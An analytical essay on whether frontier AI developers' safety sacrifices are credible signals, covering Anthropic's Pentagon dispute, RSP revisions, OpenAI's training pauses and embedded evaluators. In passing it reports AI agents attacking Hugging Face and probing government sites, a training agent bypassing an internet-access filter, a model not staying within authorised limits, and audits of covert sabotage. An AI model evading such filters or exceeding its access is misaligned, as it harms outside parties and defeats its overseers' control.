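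The edition of Platformer that discussed Altman's post also reported on a memo to staff from OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser. She wrote that Anthropic had built its story on "fear, restriction, and the idea that a small group of elites should control AI", and that OpenAI's "positive message" would win. Altman's opposition to concentrated power had become a selling point against a competitor. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, said the memo caricatured Anthropic and encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety.

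A similar contest followed in November over whether AI itself should have control. At a conference that month, Altman called a gradual handover of society's future to AI a "terrible idea" (Castro, 2026, *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*). On 20 November, an Anthropic mathematician announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous unsolved problem, that he had found with Claude. Two days later, Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Wang wanted the industry to leave its "default path", but The Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* noted that he did not say whether Meta was on it.

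Neither man named Anthropic, but Mills (2026) made the link in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will*. She reported on 25 November that rival executives were pushing back against a common view inside the company. Her unnamed sources said some employees had come to believe that humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. Anthropic's spokesperson replied that Amodei had often argued for human control and that the company trained Claude not to undermine human oversight.

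Amodei answered the same day that it was "absurd" to suggest he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. He doubted that autocracy made better decisions than democracy, but said that even if it did, people should not give up self-determination for efficiency. He said the same argument applied to government by AI. He distinguished this from letting AI complete particular tasks, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. His views on those were more mixed, but he didn't think they differed from other companies' views, according to Nash's *Anthropic CEO Denies Calling For World to ‘Surrender Human Free Will’*.

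Amodei's earlier remarks leave some room for doubt, and The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* observed that he did not address them. In February he had spoken in favour of leaving "life-critical, safety-critical" decisions to AI. That fits his distinction fairly well, since a self-driving car makes life-critical decisions without governing anyone. His 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace* is harder to reconcile with it. The essay suggested a future economy in which AI systems would distribute resources, which comes close to governing, but he offered this only as one possibility and said the distribution could derive from human values.

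Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, argues that readers can reasonably infer from Amodei's writing that he supports a handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. Teslo (2026), in *Handing over humanity*, provides some first-hand evidence that the view exists in the industry. She describes someone at a large AI company who expected a hopefully benevolent AI to rule humanity. He did not prefer this outcome, but he thought it much better than everyone dying. She doesn't identify his employer, and one conversation can't establish what Anthropic's staff believe, let alone what the company intends.

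Amodei accused some rival chief executives of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* (Mills, 2026) reports that he said they repeated slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products". *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Mustafa Suleyman, who leads Microsoft's AI work, sided with Amodei against the slogans.

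The companies' plans support Amodei's complaint. Altman and Pachocki say that automating everything would be dangerous, but they also expect AI systems to do a significant share of OpenAI's research by March 2028. Anthropic told investors that Claude wrote over 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September. Altman and Wang also had a commercial reason to speak up, because some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing over decisions is feeding a public backlash. But Amodei was competing too, saying in the same post that Anthropic had been "the most vocal and the most proactive" in acknowledging the downsides of automation.

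A single company may be unable to keep people in charge of AI, even if it sincerely promises to. In his personal essay *The Silent Consensus*, Dean Ball, who leads OpenAI's work on long-term strategy, imagines a company whose AI does research, negotiates contracts and allocates capital better than people can. If human managers only slow the company down, its owners have a strong incentive to remove them, and competition pushes other companies to do the same. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose influence this way without any AI seizing power, because voting and consumer choice matter less as AI replaces human work and thought.

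Giving everyone a capable AI would not prevent this, and could speed it up by letting more companies replace their managers with it. A company that kept people in charge might lose its customers to one that didn't. Altman, Wang and Amodei could all mean what they say about human control and still be unable to act on it without losing business, unless a law also bound their competitors.

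## Do safety claims cost the companies that make them?

Altman, Wang and Amodei all say that people should stay in charge of AI, but they can say so without giving anything up. People who want a careful developer at the frontier believe that such a company will also sacrifice money and time for safety. Ruthenis expects any laboratory to stop making such sacrifices once they become serious, while Rolfes thinks the caution attracts investment. Evidence about what companies give up should help decide between these views, but even large spending is limited evidence of commitment to safety, since companies also spend heavily on advertising.

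### Spence's signalling model

*Job Market Signaling* (1973), by the economist Michael Spence, explains what makes a costly act informative. In his model, employers can't see which applicants are able. An able worker is worth 2 to them and a less able one is worth 1. A course of study takes more effort from less able workers, so it costs them *y* but costs able workers only half of *y*. If employers pay 2 to people who finished the course and 1 to everyone else, finishing it raises a worker's pay by 1. Able workers then enrol if *y* is less than 2, and less able workers stay away if *y* is more than 1. Any course with a *y* between 1 and 2 therefore separates the two groups, even if it teaches nothing useful.

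The same reasoning applies to two AI developers that look alike from outside. One values safety for its own sake, and the other values its position in the industry. A precaution separates them only if

cost to the safety-minded developer < reputational benefit < cost to the position-minded developer.

Even when both companies lose the same amount of money, the safety-minded developer can lose less overall because it values the lower chance of disaster.

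Suppose a two-month delay would cost either developer $500 million in sales but earn it a reputation worth $350 million, through easier hiring and more trusting customers. The safety-minded developer thinks the extra testing is worth another $300 million, so it comes out $150 million ahead by waiting. The position-minded developer puts no value on the testing, so it would end up $150 million behind. Only the safety-minded developer waits, so outsiders can tell the two apart.

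Now suppose that newspapers praise the delay and large customers sign up, so that the reputation gained by waiting is worth $700 million. Waiting leaves the safety-minded developer $500 million better off and its rival $200 million better off. Both wait, so outsiders can't tell from the delay which company is safety-minded, even though each company lost $500 million in sales and each model got more testing.

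These examples assume that a good reputation is worth the same to both developers, but a developer that cares about rank probably values it more. If the reputation in the first example were worth $550 million to that developer, it would copy the delay, and the delay would no longer distinguish the two.

Outsiders also learn little from a precaution that a law or an accident forced, because either kind of developer would have taken it. To judge a sacrifice, they therefore need to know what the company gave up, what it gained and whether it had a choice.

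### Calvin's list and Amodei's list

On 21 October 2026, Amodei listed nine decisions that he said had cost Anthropic commercially but made AI safer, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). He was answering nine complaints from Nathan Calvin, chief strategy officer of the advocacy group Encode AI. Two days earlier, Calvin had written that Anthropic's answer to critics of its leaked draft bill was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the issue. The table compares the main items on both lists.

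| Decision | Listed by | Cost to Anthropic | Gain to Anthropic | Free choice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos until June 2026 | Amodei | Part of its lead over rivals | Time to build safeguards; goodwill | Apparently |
| Strict biological safeguards | Amodei | Some sales to biologists | Less risk of a disaster involving Claude | Yes |
| Backing California's SB 53 | Amodei | Political friction | Rivals must disclose more | Yes |
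| Refusing the Pentagon's terms | Amodei | Contracts, and the risk of much larger losses | Publicity and new users | Yes, but it could not choose the punishment |
| Supporting chip export controls and turning away Chinese-controlled customers | Amodei | Lost sales | Slower Chinese competitors | Yes |
| Giving 5% in stock to a public benefit fund | Amodei | A smaller share for other owners | Goodwill | Yes |
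| Computing deals worth $500 billion and a team designing its own chips | Calvin | Enormous spending | Capacity to stay at the frontier | Yes |
| Using Claude and large amounts of computing power to speed up AI research | Calvin | Computing power it could have sold | Faster progress | Yes |
| Loosening the RSP and adding a weaker compliance framework | Calvin | Some of its reputation for caution | Freedom to keep going | Disputed, since Anthropic blames competition |
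| Playing down Claude's hacking incidents in a letter to Congress | Calvin | Credibility, once it walked the letter back | Less alarm at first | Yes |
| Circulating the draft bill | Calvin | A backlash | Possible relief from state laws | Yes |

Anthropic's computing deals are its largest spending and cost far more than most of what Amodei listed. But any developer that wanted to lead would sign such deals if it could, so despite their price, outsiders cannot tell from them which kind of developer Anthropic is. Amodei calls the deals ordinary business and says they predate his September call to slow down. That is a fair defence against the charge of hypocrisy, since his race to the top also requires a company to stay at the frontier.

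Amodei's best example of a commercial cost is Mythos. Anthropic had models of this class in February 2026 but did not put them on general sale until June, after it had built stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, a small group of partners used them for cyber defence. Amodei wrote that Anthropic "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". In October the company said that GLM-5.3, a Chinese model, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws. Anthropic's lead over China in that one skill lasted about eight months, and most customers could not buy Mythos for about four of them.

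The delay may still have cost Anthropic less than this suggests. If it lacked the computing power to serve everyone in February, it could not have made the lost sales anyway. It could also use Mythos for its own research while customers waited, which would have protected its technical lead. And a developer concerned with its own position might have waited too, because a wave of hacking carried out with its model would have badly harmed it.

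Amodei said Anthropic's biological safeguards are so strict that biologists joke about them, and that rivals sometimes use this to win customers. Losing sales this way is a cost that can distinguish careful developers from less careful ones, because the less careful company gets the revenue. But Amodei gave no figure for the lost sales, and the safeguards also protect Anthropic, which would suffer if someone used Claude to make a weapon.

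Anthropic's support for SB 53 cost it little in compliance. Albergotti (2025), in *How California's AI safety proposal could pose more risks*, reported that Anthropic expected the bill only to formalise what it and other developers already did. Its support probably hurt it more politically, as Amodei said regulation was very unpopular at the time. OpenAI could have won the same praise by backing the bill, but it warned legislators that they might do to AI what California's environmental review law had done to house building. Anthropic's support is fairly informative because a close rival turned down the same opportunity.

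OpenAI's support for another California law came too late to help the bill pass or to cost the company anything. On 9 September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed a bill setting rules for independent auditors of AI products. Around the time Newsom's office announced the signing, OpenAI executive Chris Lehane said the company would support the bill, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings* (2026). On the same day, OpenAI also called for mandatory national safety requirements, which could cost it more, but only if Congress passed them.

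In dollars, the gift of stock may be the largest sacrifice on Amodei's list. If it is 5% of the whole company, it would be worth about $100 billion at the $2 trillion valuation mentioned in NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Warns US Government Actions Could Hurt Customer Ties Ahead Of IPO*. But one of Ruthenis's commenters argued that laboratories protect their schedules more than their budgets. Giving away stock does not slow anyone down, so a developer that cared mainly about leading could make the gift and keep its lead.

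The letter to Congress may be the most revealing item on Calvin's list, because candour would have hurt Anthropic. After Claude hacked outsiders, Anthropic told Congress that the incidents were "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration, rather than evidence of misaligned goals". A less comfortable explanation would have alarmed lawmakers and perhaps customers, so giving it straight away would have been a costly signal. Anthropic later walked the letter back, and it is one of the three items Amodei conceded.

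Amodei believes that his list far outweighs Calvin's. But both men chose items that supported their case, so comparing the totals provides little evidence for either side. Mowshowitz accepts that Amodei's decisions cost Anthropic a lot and doesn't think any of them was a scheme. But he thinks other legitimate considerations left the company without a real choice in several cases, sometimes in ways the public could not see. If so, a developer concerned with its own position might have made some of the same decisions.

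### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

The Pentagon began using Claude in March 2025 under a special usage policy, and six months later it insisted that the model be available for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and on lethal autonomous warfare. That account comes from Anthropic's court petition, as summarised in The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. On 24 February 2026, Hegseth met Amodei and gave him three days to accept the Pentagon's wording. Anthropic refused on the 26th, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which took its dates from the appeals court's opinion.

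On 27 February, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology. Within hours, OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon, and Murgia writes that Google followed. Hegseth formally declared Anthropic a supply chain risk on 3 March, and three days later the Pentagon ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

Replacing Claude took longer than the 180 days allowed. In June, the department was testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). That month, it said it had moved at least two-thirds of its AI workflows off Anthropic's models (Fortune, 2026). By 11 September, after the deadline had passed, officials still expected to need until October to move all classified work (Vincent, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*,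 2026).

**What it cost.** Anthropic's executives gave estimates in March, when they were asking the courts to block the designation. Business Standard's *Anthropic says Pentagon blacklisting could hit sales, harm reputation* lists the main ones:

- The company expected an immediate loss of more than $150 million in annual recurring revenue from Defense Department contracts.
- If defence contractors also left, more than $500 million in expected public-sector revenue could shrink or disappear.
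- Across the whole business, 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars".
- A partner working for the Food and Drug Administration had already switched to a rival model, ending a possible $100 million in future business.
- The dispute had disrupted negotiations with financial institutions worth about $180 million.

A company asking a court for protection has reason to emphasise the damage. In its prospectus, published seven months later, Anthropic put government contracts at less than 1% of annual revenue. The company took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, and at that pace the lost $150 million a year would be about 0.5% of revenue. The government's share may be low partly because the Pentagon was already leaving, and Anthropic still warned in the prospectus of "material revenue losses". The company was also growing so fast that a loss of a billion dollars might not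 be visible in its total revenue.

Anthropic's losses could still grow. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer warns that federal contractors who rely on Claude face legal risk unless Anthropic wins. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that Anthropic asked the full appeals court in October to rehear the case, and that the government opposed the request on 18 November. Two days later, Morse (2026) argued in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that the court's record made a rehearing likely.

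Claude gained users, and its app rose to first place in Apple's US App Store. Its downloads rose 37% on the Friday of Trump's order and 51% on the Saturday, according to figures from the research firm Sensor Tower in Republic World's *ChatGPT Fallout* (2026). The number of Americans uninstalling ChatGPT rose 295% that Saturday from the day before. At $20 a month, about 625,000 new subscribers would replace the revenue from the lost Defense Department contracts.

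Not all of Claude's growth came from the dispute. In Newsmax's *Claude Tops ChatGPT in Apple App Store* (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said sign-ups had set a record every day of the previous week, which began before Trump's order. The spokesperson also said paid subscribers had more than doubled since the start of the year. Many people who download an app in protest never pay for it.

Anthropic had to decide whether to refuse on 26 February, before it knew how the government or the public would react, so the outcome doesn't show that it refused for marketing reasons. Even a one-in-ten chance of losing $5 billion would have been an expected loss of $500 million, more than three times the annual revenue it expected to lose from defence contracts. The government clearly had the power to punish the company, while nobody could guarantee that refusing would take its app to the top of the App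 Store. A developer concerned mainly with its position would probably have signed, so the refusal is good evidence that Anthropic cared about the two restrictions themselves.

Anthropic may also have refused because it feared losing staff. It hires people who believe in its mission, and giving in to the Pentagon might have driven away researchers it could not easily replace. In *There are no heroes in commercial AI*, Marcus praised the refusal but pointed out that the Pentagon had used Claude to help choose targets both before the dispute and after it began. He presumes that Anthropic consented. Its stand was therefore narrower than a refusal to take part in war, and it had kept the military as a customer for as long as it could within its two limits.

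### OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon

OpenAI's quick deal with the Pentagon looks like the choice of a position-minded developer, but the public evidence is too thin to be sure. OpenAI said that the Pentagon had agreed to its safety red lines, according to Market Realist's *One AI app has taken over the no.1 spot on App Store*. The contract's exact wording would show whether those red lines were as strict as Anthropic's, in which case OpenAI kept its principles and the Pentagon as a customer, or only repeated what the law already forbade, in which case it accepted terms that Anthropic had refused.

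A California court found in August that the government had retaliated against Anthropic and violated its right to free speech, Nolan reported. The government may therefore have objected to Anthropic's public criticism as well as its terms. If so, the Pentagon might have given a company that kept quiet the same terms it had just refused Anthropic.

OpenAI also suffered for its choice. In addition to the uninstalls, ChatGPT's US downloads fell 13% on the Saturday and another 5% on the Sunday, and one-star reviews rose sharply. If users reliably punish companies that work with the military and reward those that refuse, every developer will have a reputational reason to refuse, as in the second example above. Outsiders would then learn less from the next refusal than they did from Anthropic's.

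### OpenAI's pauses and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI made its clearest sacrifices in 2026 after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July. On 18 August it announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks. It also delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until 28 August, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. On 3 September it began releasing its flagship model, GPT-6 Astra.

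A second, much broader pause came later that month. On 20 September, an agent in training got past a filter that restricted its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run. By 25 September, it had said it would "pause all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use" for its most capable models, the Press Trust of India reported in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Tool use means letting a model operate software, such as a web browser. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to incidents that summer in which OpenAI's agents had probed US government websites.

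On 28 September Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

The cost of these decisions is hard to estimate. A two-week pause in training costs a company far less than two weeks of revenue, because it can keep selling its released models and use some of the idle chips for other work. Shelving a model could cost more, especially if customers move to a rival with a newer one. A good estimate would require OpenAI's sales forecasts for GPT-6.1 Astra and a record of how it used the idle chips.

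OpenAI also had commercial reasons to shelve the model. Businesses give AI agents access to their files and accounts, and few would want an agent that ignores its limits, so a company that cared only about sales might have shelved it too. The decision shows that OpenAI ran tests and acted on the results, which some companies would not have done, but it is little evidence of how much profit OpenAI would give up for safety.

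OpenAI was under legal pressure as well. Mowshowitz noted in October, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, that eight states suing the company wanted a court to stop it from testing advanced models until it had adequate safeguards. NDTV Profit reported that the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the whole industry. If a court may soon order a pause, a company gives up less by pausing first, and it can tell the judge it acted voluntarily.

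The pause also helped OpenAI answer critics of its motives. Its spokesperson Liz Bourgeois told the Associated Press that safe development "starts with what companies like ours do ourselves", according to the Los Angeles Times.

The breadth of the September pause is the best evidence that OpenAI was doing more than managing its image. A company that wanted only to get back to work could have repaired the filter and restarted the one affected run. But OpenAI had already had several similar incidents and may not have known where the next would happen. Another serious attack could have badly damaged its business, so a company protecting only its own interests might also have stopped everything.

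OpenAI said it would resume training only when it was confident that it had additional safeguards. How it applies that condition will be more informative than the pause itself. The longer it waits while rivals release better models, the harder it will be to attribute the pause to commercial interest. The same scrutiny is needed for Anthropic's decision to delay training its next model by at least six weeks, which Amodei announced on 30 November in a post quoted in Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*.

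### Google DeepMind, xAI and Meta

There is less public evidence of sacrifices by other developers. Google reached an agreement with the Pentagon, so it did not take the risk Anthropic took, but the agreement does not show which limits, if any, Google asked for. The same is true of xAI, whose models the Pentagon tested as possible replacements for Claude. DeepMind's founders may have made a sacrifice much earlier, if Yudkowsky's account of the sale to Google is right.

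Meta put $65 million into a political campaign on AI for the 2026 midterm elections and later took back $25 million, according to a journalist's post that Mowshowitz reproduced. Mowshowitz describes this as money for opposing regulation. The remaining $40 million is a costly signal that Meta wants fewer rules, but Meta may still care about safety and think the proposed rules are bad. Taking back the $25 million saved Meta money, so it wasn't a sacrifice for safety. It probably wasn't meant to impress the public either, since Meta did it quietly.

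### Audited costs and hidden sacrifices

Independent auditors could resolve some of these disputes by reading the forecasts that executives made before each decision. For Mythos, they would check how much computing power Anthropic had in February, how many sales it expected to lose and whether it kept using the model for its own research. For GPT-6.1 Astra, they would check whether OpenAI thought customers would have bought the model despite its faults. For the Pentagon dispute, the most useful documents would be whatever Anthropic's leaders wrote before 26 February about the likely punishment and publicity.

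Forecasts made at the time of a safety decision are better evidence than the final accounts, because a company can accept a large expected loss and then lose little through luck. They are also better than estimates executives produce later for a judge, a critic or investors. But auditors would still have to compare the forecasts with private messages from the time, since executives who expected an audit might exaggerate the cost of a decision they had already made for other reasons.

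A sacrifice that a company expects nobody to learn about would be even stronger evidence, because it does nothing for the company's reputation. A developer motivated by position would have no reason to make it, unless it also avoided some other loss, such as a lawsuit. Outsiders might find such decisions years later in court documents, as they found the early emails of OpenAI's founders, or hear about them from former employees. Companies could also agree to let an outside body open a random sample of old decisions after several years. They could then hope for some eventual credit, but a small chance of praise years later would rarely justify losing hundreds of millions of dollars.

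Finding no hidden sacrifices would prove much less. In the first example above, the safety-minded developer valued the extra testing at $300 million, but the delay cost it $500 million in sales. It waited only because it also gained a reputation worth $350 million. If nobody could have found out about the delay, it would have released the model on time, even though it cared about safety.

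## Who decides whether a developer is responsible?

Independent auditors could settle many arguments about how much a developer gives up for safety, but someone has to choose the auditors and decide what they may read, and at present that is usually the developer.

Self-certification gives a developer five powers: to write the safety standard, assess itself against it, choose the assessors, decide what the public can read, and change the standard later. A learner driver has none of these powers. The government writes the test, and the learner can't choose the examiner or change the rules after failing. The power to change the standard can undo limits on the other four, because a company that has accepted a strict standard and an honest examiner can still loosen the standard when it is about to fail.

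Other industries divide these powers among several organisations. The State of AI gives the example of ISO/IEC 27001, a certificate for information security. One body inspects the company, and a national accreditation body checks the inspectors. Frontier AI has nothing similar yet.

### How Anthropic's promise to pause changed

Anthropic's first RSP, published in September 2023, sorted safeguards into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), with stricter levels for more capable models. In a passage quoted by PC Gamer, it required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if it could not keep up with the safety procedures. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, also describes this as a commitment to pause.

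The promise always had exceptions. The 2023 text allowed for looser rules in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state building AI recklessly. The October 2024 version added that if another developer passed a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own.

The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists other changes from those years, some of which made the policy easier to comply with. In October 2024 the company extended the maximum time between full assessments from three months to six, saying that the shorter cycle had led teams to test often rather than well. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before its models reached that level.

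On 14 May 2025 Anthropic stopped requiring its ASL-3 security to prevent theft by sophisticated insiders. It activated ASL-3 safeguards for the first time that month. The company explained that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users getting around a model's restrictions, and that theft by a few employees would add little. That may be correct, but an outsider can't easily tell whether a company has corrected a mistake in its standard or found the standard too hard to meet.

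Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped the general promise to pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of what its rivals do from its recommendations for the whole industry. It says of those recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. First, its tests had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but passing them was not enough to show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial did not settle the question either, partly because such trials take so long that more powerful models appear before they finish. Second, the federal government had done little about safety. Third, one company might be unable to provide the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited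 a report in which the research organisation RAND calls the highest level of protection against theft "currently not possible".

The company also argued that if careful developers paused alone, the least careful would set the pace. In a statement reported by Firstpost, it blamed "heightened competition" and weak regulation.

Critics answer that the promise was supposed to withstand competition, since a pause that depends on rivals pausing too is much easier to offer. Some of Anthropic's staff had told outsiders that the policy bound the company as Odysseus was bound to the mast, so that he could not steer towards the Sirens. Mowshowitz wrote in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some no longer put any value on such promises from any laboratory.

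Anthropic replies that it always intended the policy to change as it learned more, and Amodei has defended the new version as necessary for flexibility. The company did follow its own procedure for changing the rules. But it admits in the new policy that the situation it was preparing for, in which a careful developer pauses and reckless ones overtake it, "has not yet arisen". Anthropic therefore gave up the promise before it had to keep it. That was more honest than waiting for a crisis and breaking it, but it means nobody will find out whether Anthropic would have kept it.

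### Who holds the five powers at Anthropic

Anthropic still writes its own standard. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee who oversees the standard, propose changes. The board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects some of the company's directors and whose members own no Anthropic stock.

Anthropic's staff also do most of the measuring. They write a Risk Report every three to six months, and the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide whether it is good enough. The board and the Trust must also approve the report if the company relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the danger from other developers' models. At least 200 employees see the full version, and the company promises to protect any who report a breach of the policy.

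Anthropic chooses outside reviewers, but since April 2026 the Trust has had to approve the choice, and it can also demand a review. Reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company. They can publish criticism of it as long as they don't reveal confidential information.

But the policy requires an outside review only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out so much that readers could not judge the risk for themselves. A model counts as highly capable if it could replace all of Anthropic's research staff at a competitive cost, or if automated research has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic decides whether a model meets this definition, which it revised in April and July.

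The July revision considered a case where AI greatly speeds up research but other obstacles keep the overall pace the same. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold, because it wants the threshold to catch runaway acceleration. The definition is reasonable, but the company that wrote it also decides when it must let a reviewer in.

The same definition applies to what remains of the promise to pause. Anthropic must delay if it has or is about to have a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon catch up. The delay lasts until Anthropic can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its relevant competitors can make such an argument, a second promise requires Anthropic to match or exceed their precautions. Neither promise covers a close race against careless rivals, the case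 Anthropic's founders feared most. The company says it would strongly consider pausing in other cases too, and in November it delayed for six weeks without having promised to.

### OpenAI's rule for responding to rivals

OpenAI's equivalent of the RSP is its Preparedness Framework. When OpenAI revised the framework in April 2025, it said it might adjust its requirements if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the risk had changed, announce the adjustment, and check that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI also promised to remain more protective than the other developer.

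TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*, a Romanian summary of reporting by Fortune, contrasted this with OpenAI's earlier policy of not releasing any model above "medium" risk. The same revision stopped treating mass manipulation as a critical risk. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI researcher, said the company was quietly reducing its commitments by no longer requiring tests of every fine-tuned model (one trained further for a particular purpose). He still welcomed the effort put into the update.

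OpenAI's conditions are better than none, but OpenAI itself decides whether they are met. It judges whether the rival's safeguards are comparable, although it can't see most of those safeguards, and whether a change would add to the danger. Anthropic's policy has the same weakness. A developer that wants to release a model has a reason to think poorly of its competitor's precautions, and Babcock and Loewenstein's experiments with students show how easily people reach the judgment that suits them.

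An outside assessor could reduce this problem without forbidding adjustments. OpenAI could still respond when a rival raised the risk, but it would first have to persuade the assessor that the risk had really risen.

### What embedded evaluators can do

Amodei's proposal of September 2026 would let outsiders do some of the measuring. Embedded evaluators would watch models in training, talk to staff and examine how the company builds and deploys its systems. Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* quotes his pledge that the evaluators could publish key findings "without editorial control". After Altman promised to match the plan, OpenAI said assessors should have "editorial independence".

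Two former government evaluators had doubts from the start. Andrew Strait, who had recently left Britain's AI Security Institute, said in the Associated Press article carried by the Los Angeles Times that AI has no universal testing standards like those for restaurants or aviation. Conrad Stosz formerly led the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US agency that already tests models some companies volunteer. He pointed out that the companies weren't asking for more oversight from the agency and preferred to choose their own evaluators. He also wondered whether embedded evaluators could investigate thoroughly and stay independent.

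Anthropic's first embedded evaluator is Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic will pay for the work directly, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess. Accenture might also struggle to meet the conflict-of-interest rules in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, but those rules cover reviewers of Risk Reports, not embedded evaluators.

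*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), by Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues, describes an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat that shows why it matters whether auditors depend on the companies they audit. Factories normally hired and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and the auditors often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less. Because the researchers made these changes together, we can't tell how much each one contributed. AI evaluators may care more about their reputations than those auditors did, but they too may want the company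 to hire them again.

Unnamed sources told Reuters that, as late as 5 October, Anthropic and OpenAI were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic said this did not describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had worked with before would control their conclusions and what they published. It kept a right to approve reports from evaluators it had not worked with before, which is hard to reconcile with Amodei's pledge. OpenAI said it wanted only to redact confidential information, not to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose major redactions.

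Developers have a legitimate reason to protect trade secrets, because an evaluator could carry one company's methods to another. But how a developer trained a model may be both a valuable secret and the best explanation of why the model misbehaves. A company that controls redactions could therefore hide a serious problem by calling it a trade secret.

By mid-October Anthropic had given employee-level access to a team from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit that tests advanced AI. Jacob Krell, a security consultant quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, welcomed this but said that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He noted that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners.

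METR's work at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack shows the limits of a small team. Two METR staff and a researcher from another non-profit spent six days on site. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that they had so much material to read that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's.

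### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

On 16 November 2026, OpenAI published *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which announced agreements with four assessors. The table draws on Mother Jones's account of the terms and on Mowshowitz's in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI, and whether safeguards would notice | Four months; OpenAI selects the staff it may interview and can withhold information |
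| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run; narrower than the survey METR had proposed |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks; it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | It works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some findings |

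This is less than Altman promised. Mowshowitz notes that the assessors have no access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages, and that none of them will check whether the company follows its own safety rules. But according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors can still receive source code, training data and unreleased models, depending on what each evaluation needs. Apollo will publish two reports, and OpenAI may not request a redaction simply because a finding is unfavourable.

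Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. The rule is a fairly good compromise if employees are willing to talk, because it protects OpenAI from rumours and lets Apollo warn readers when something is missing.

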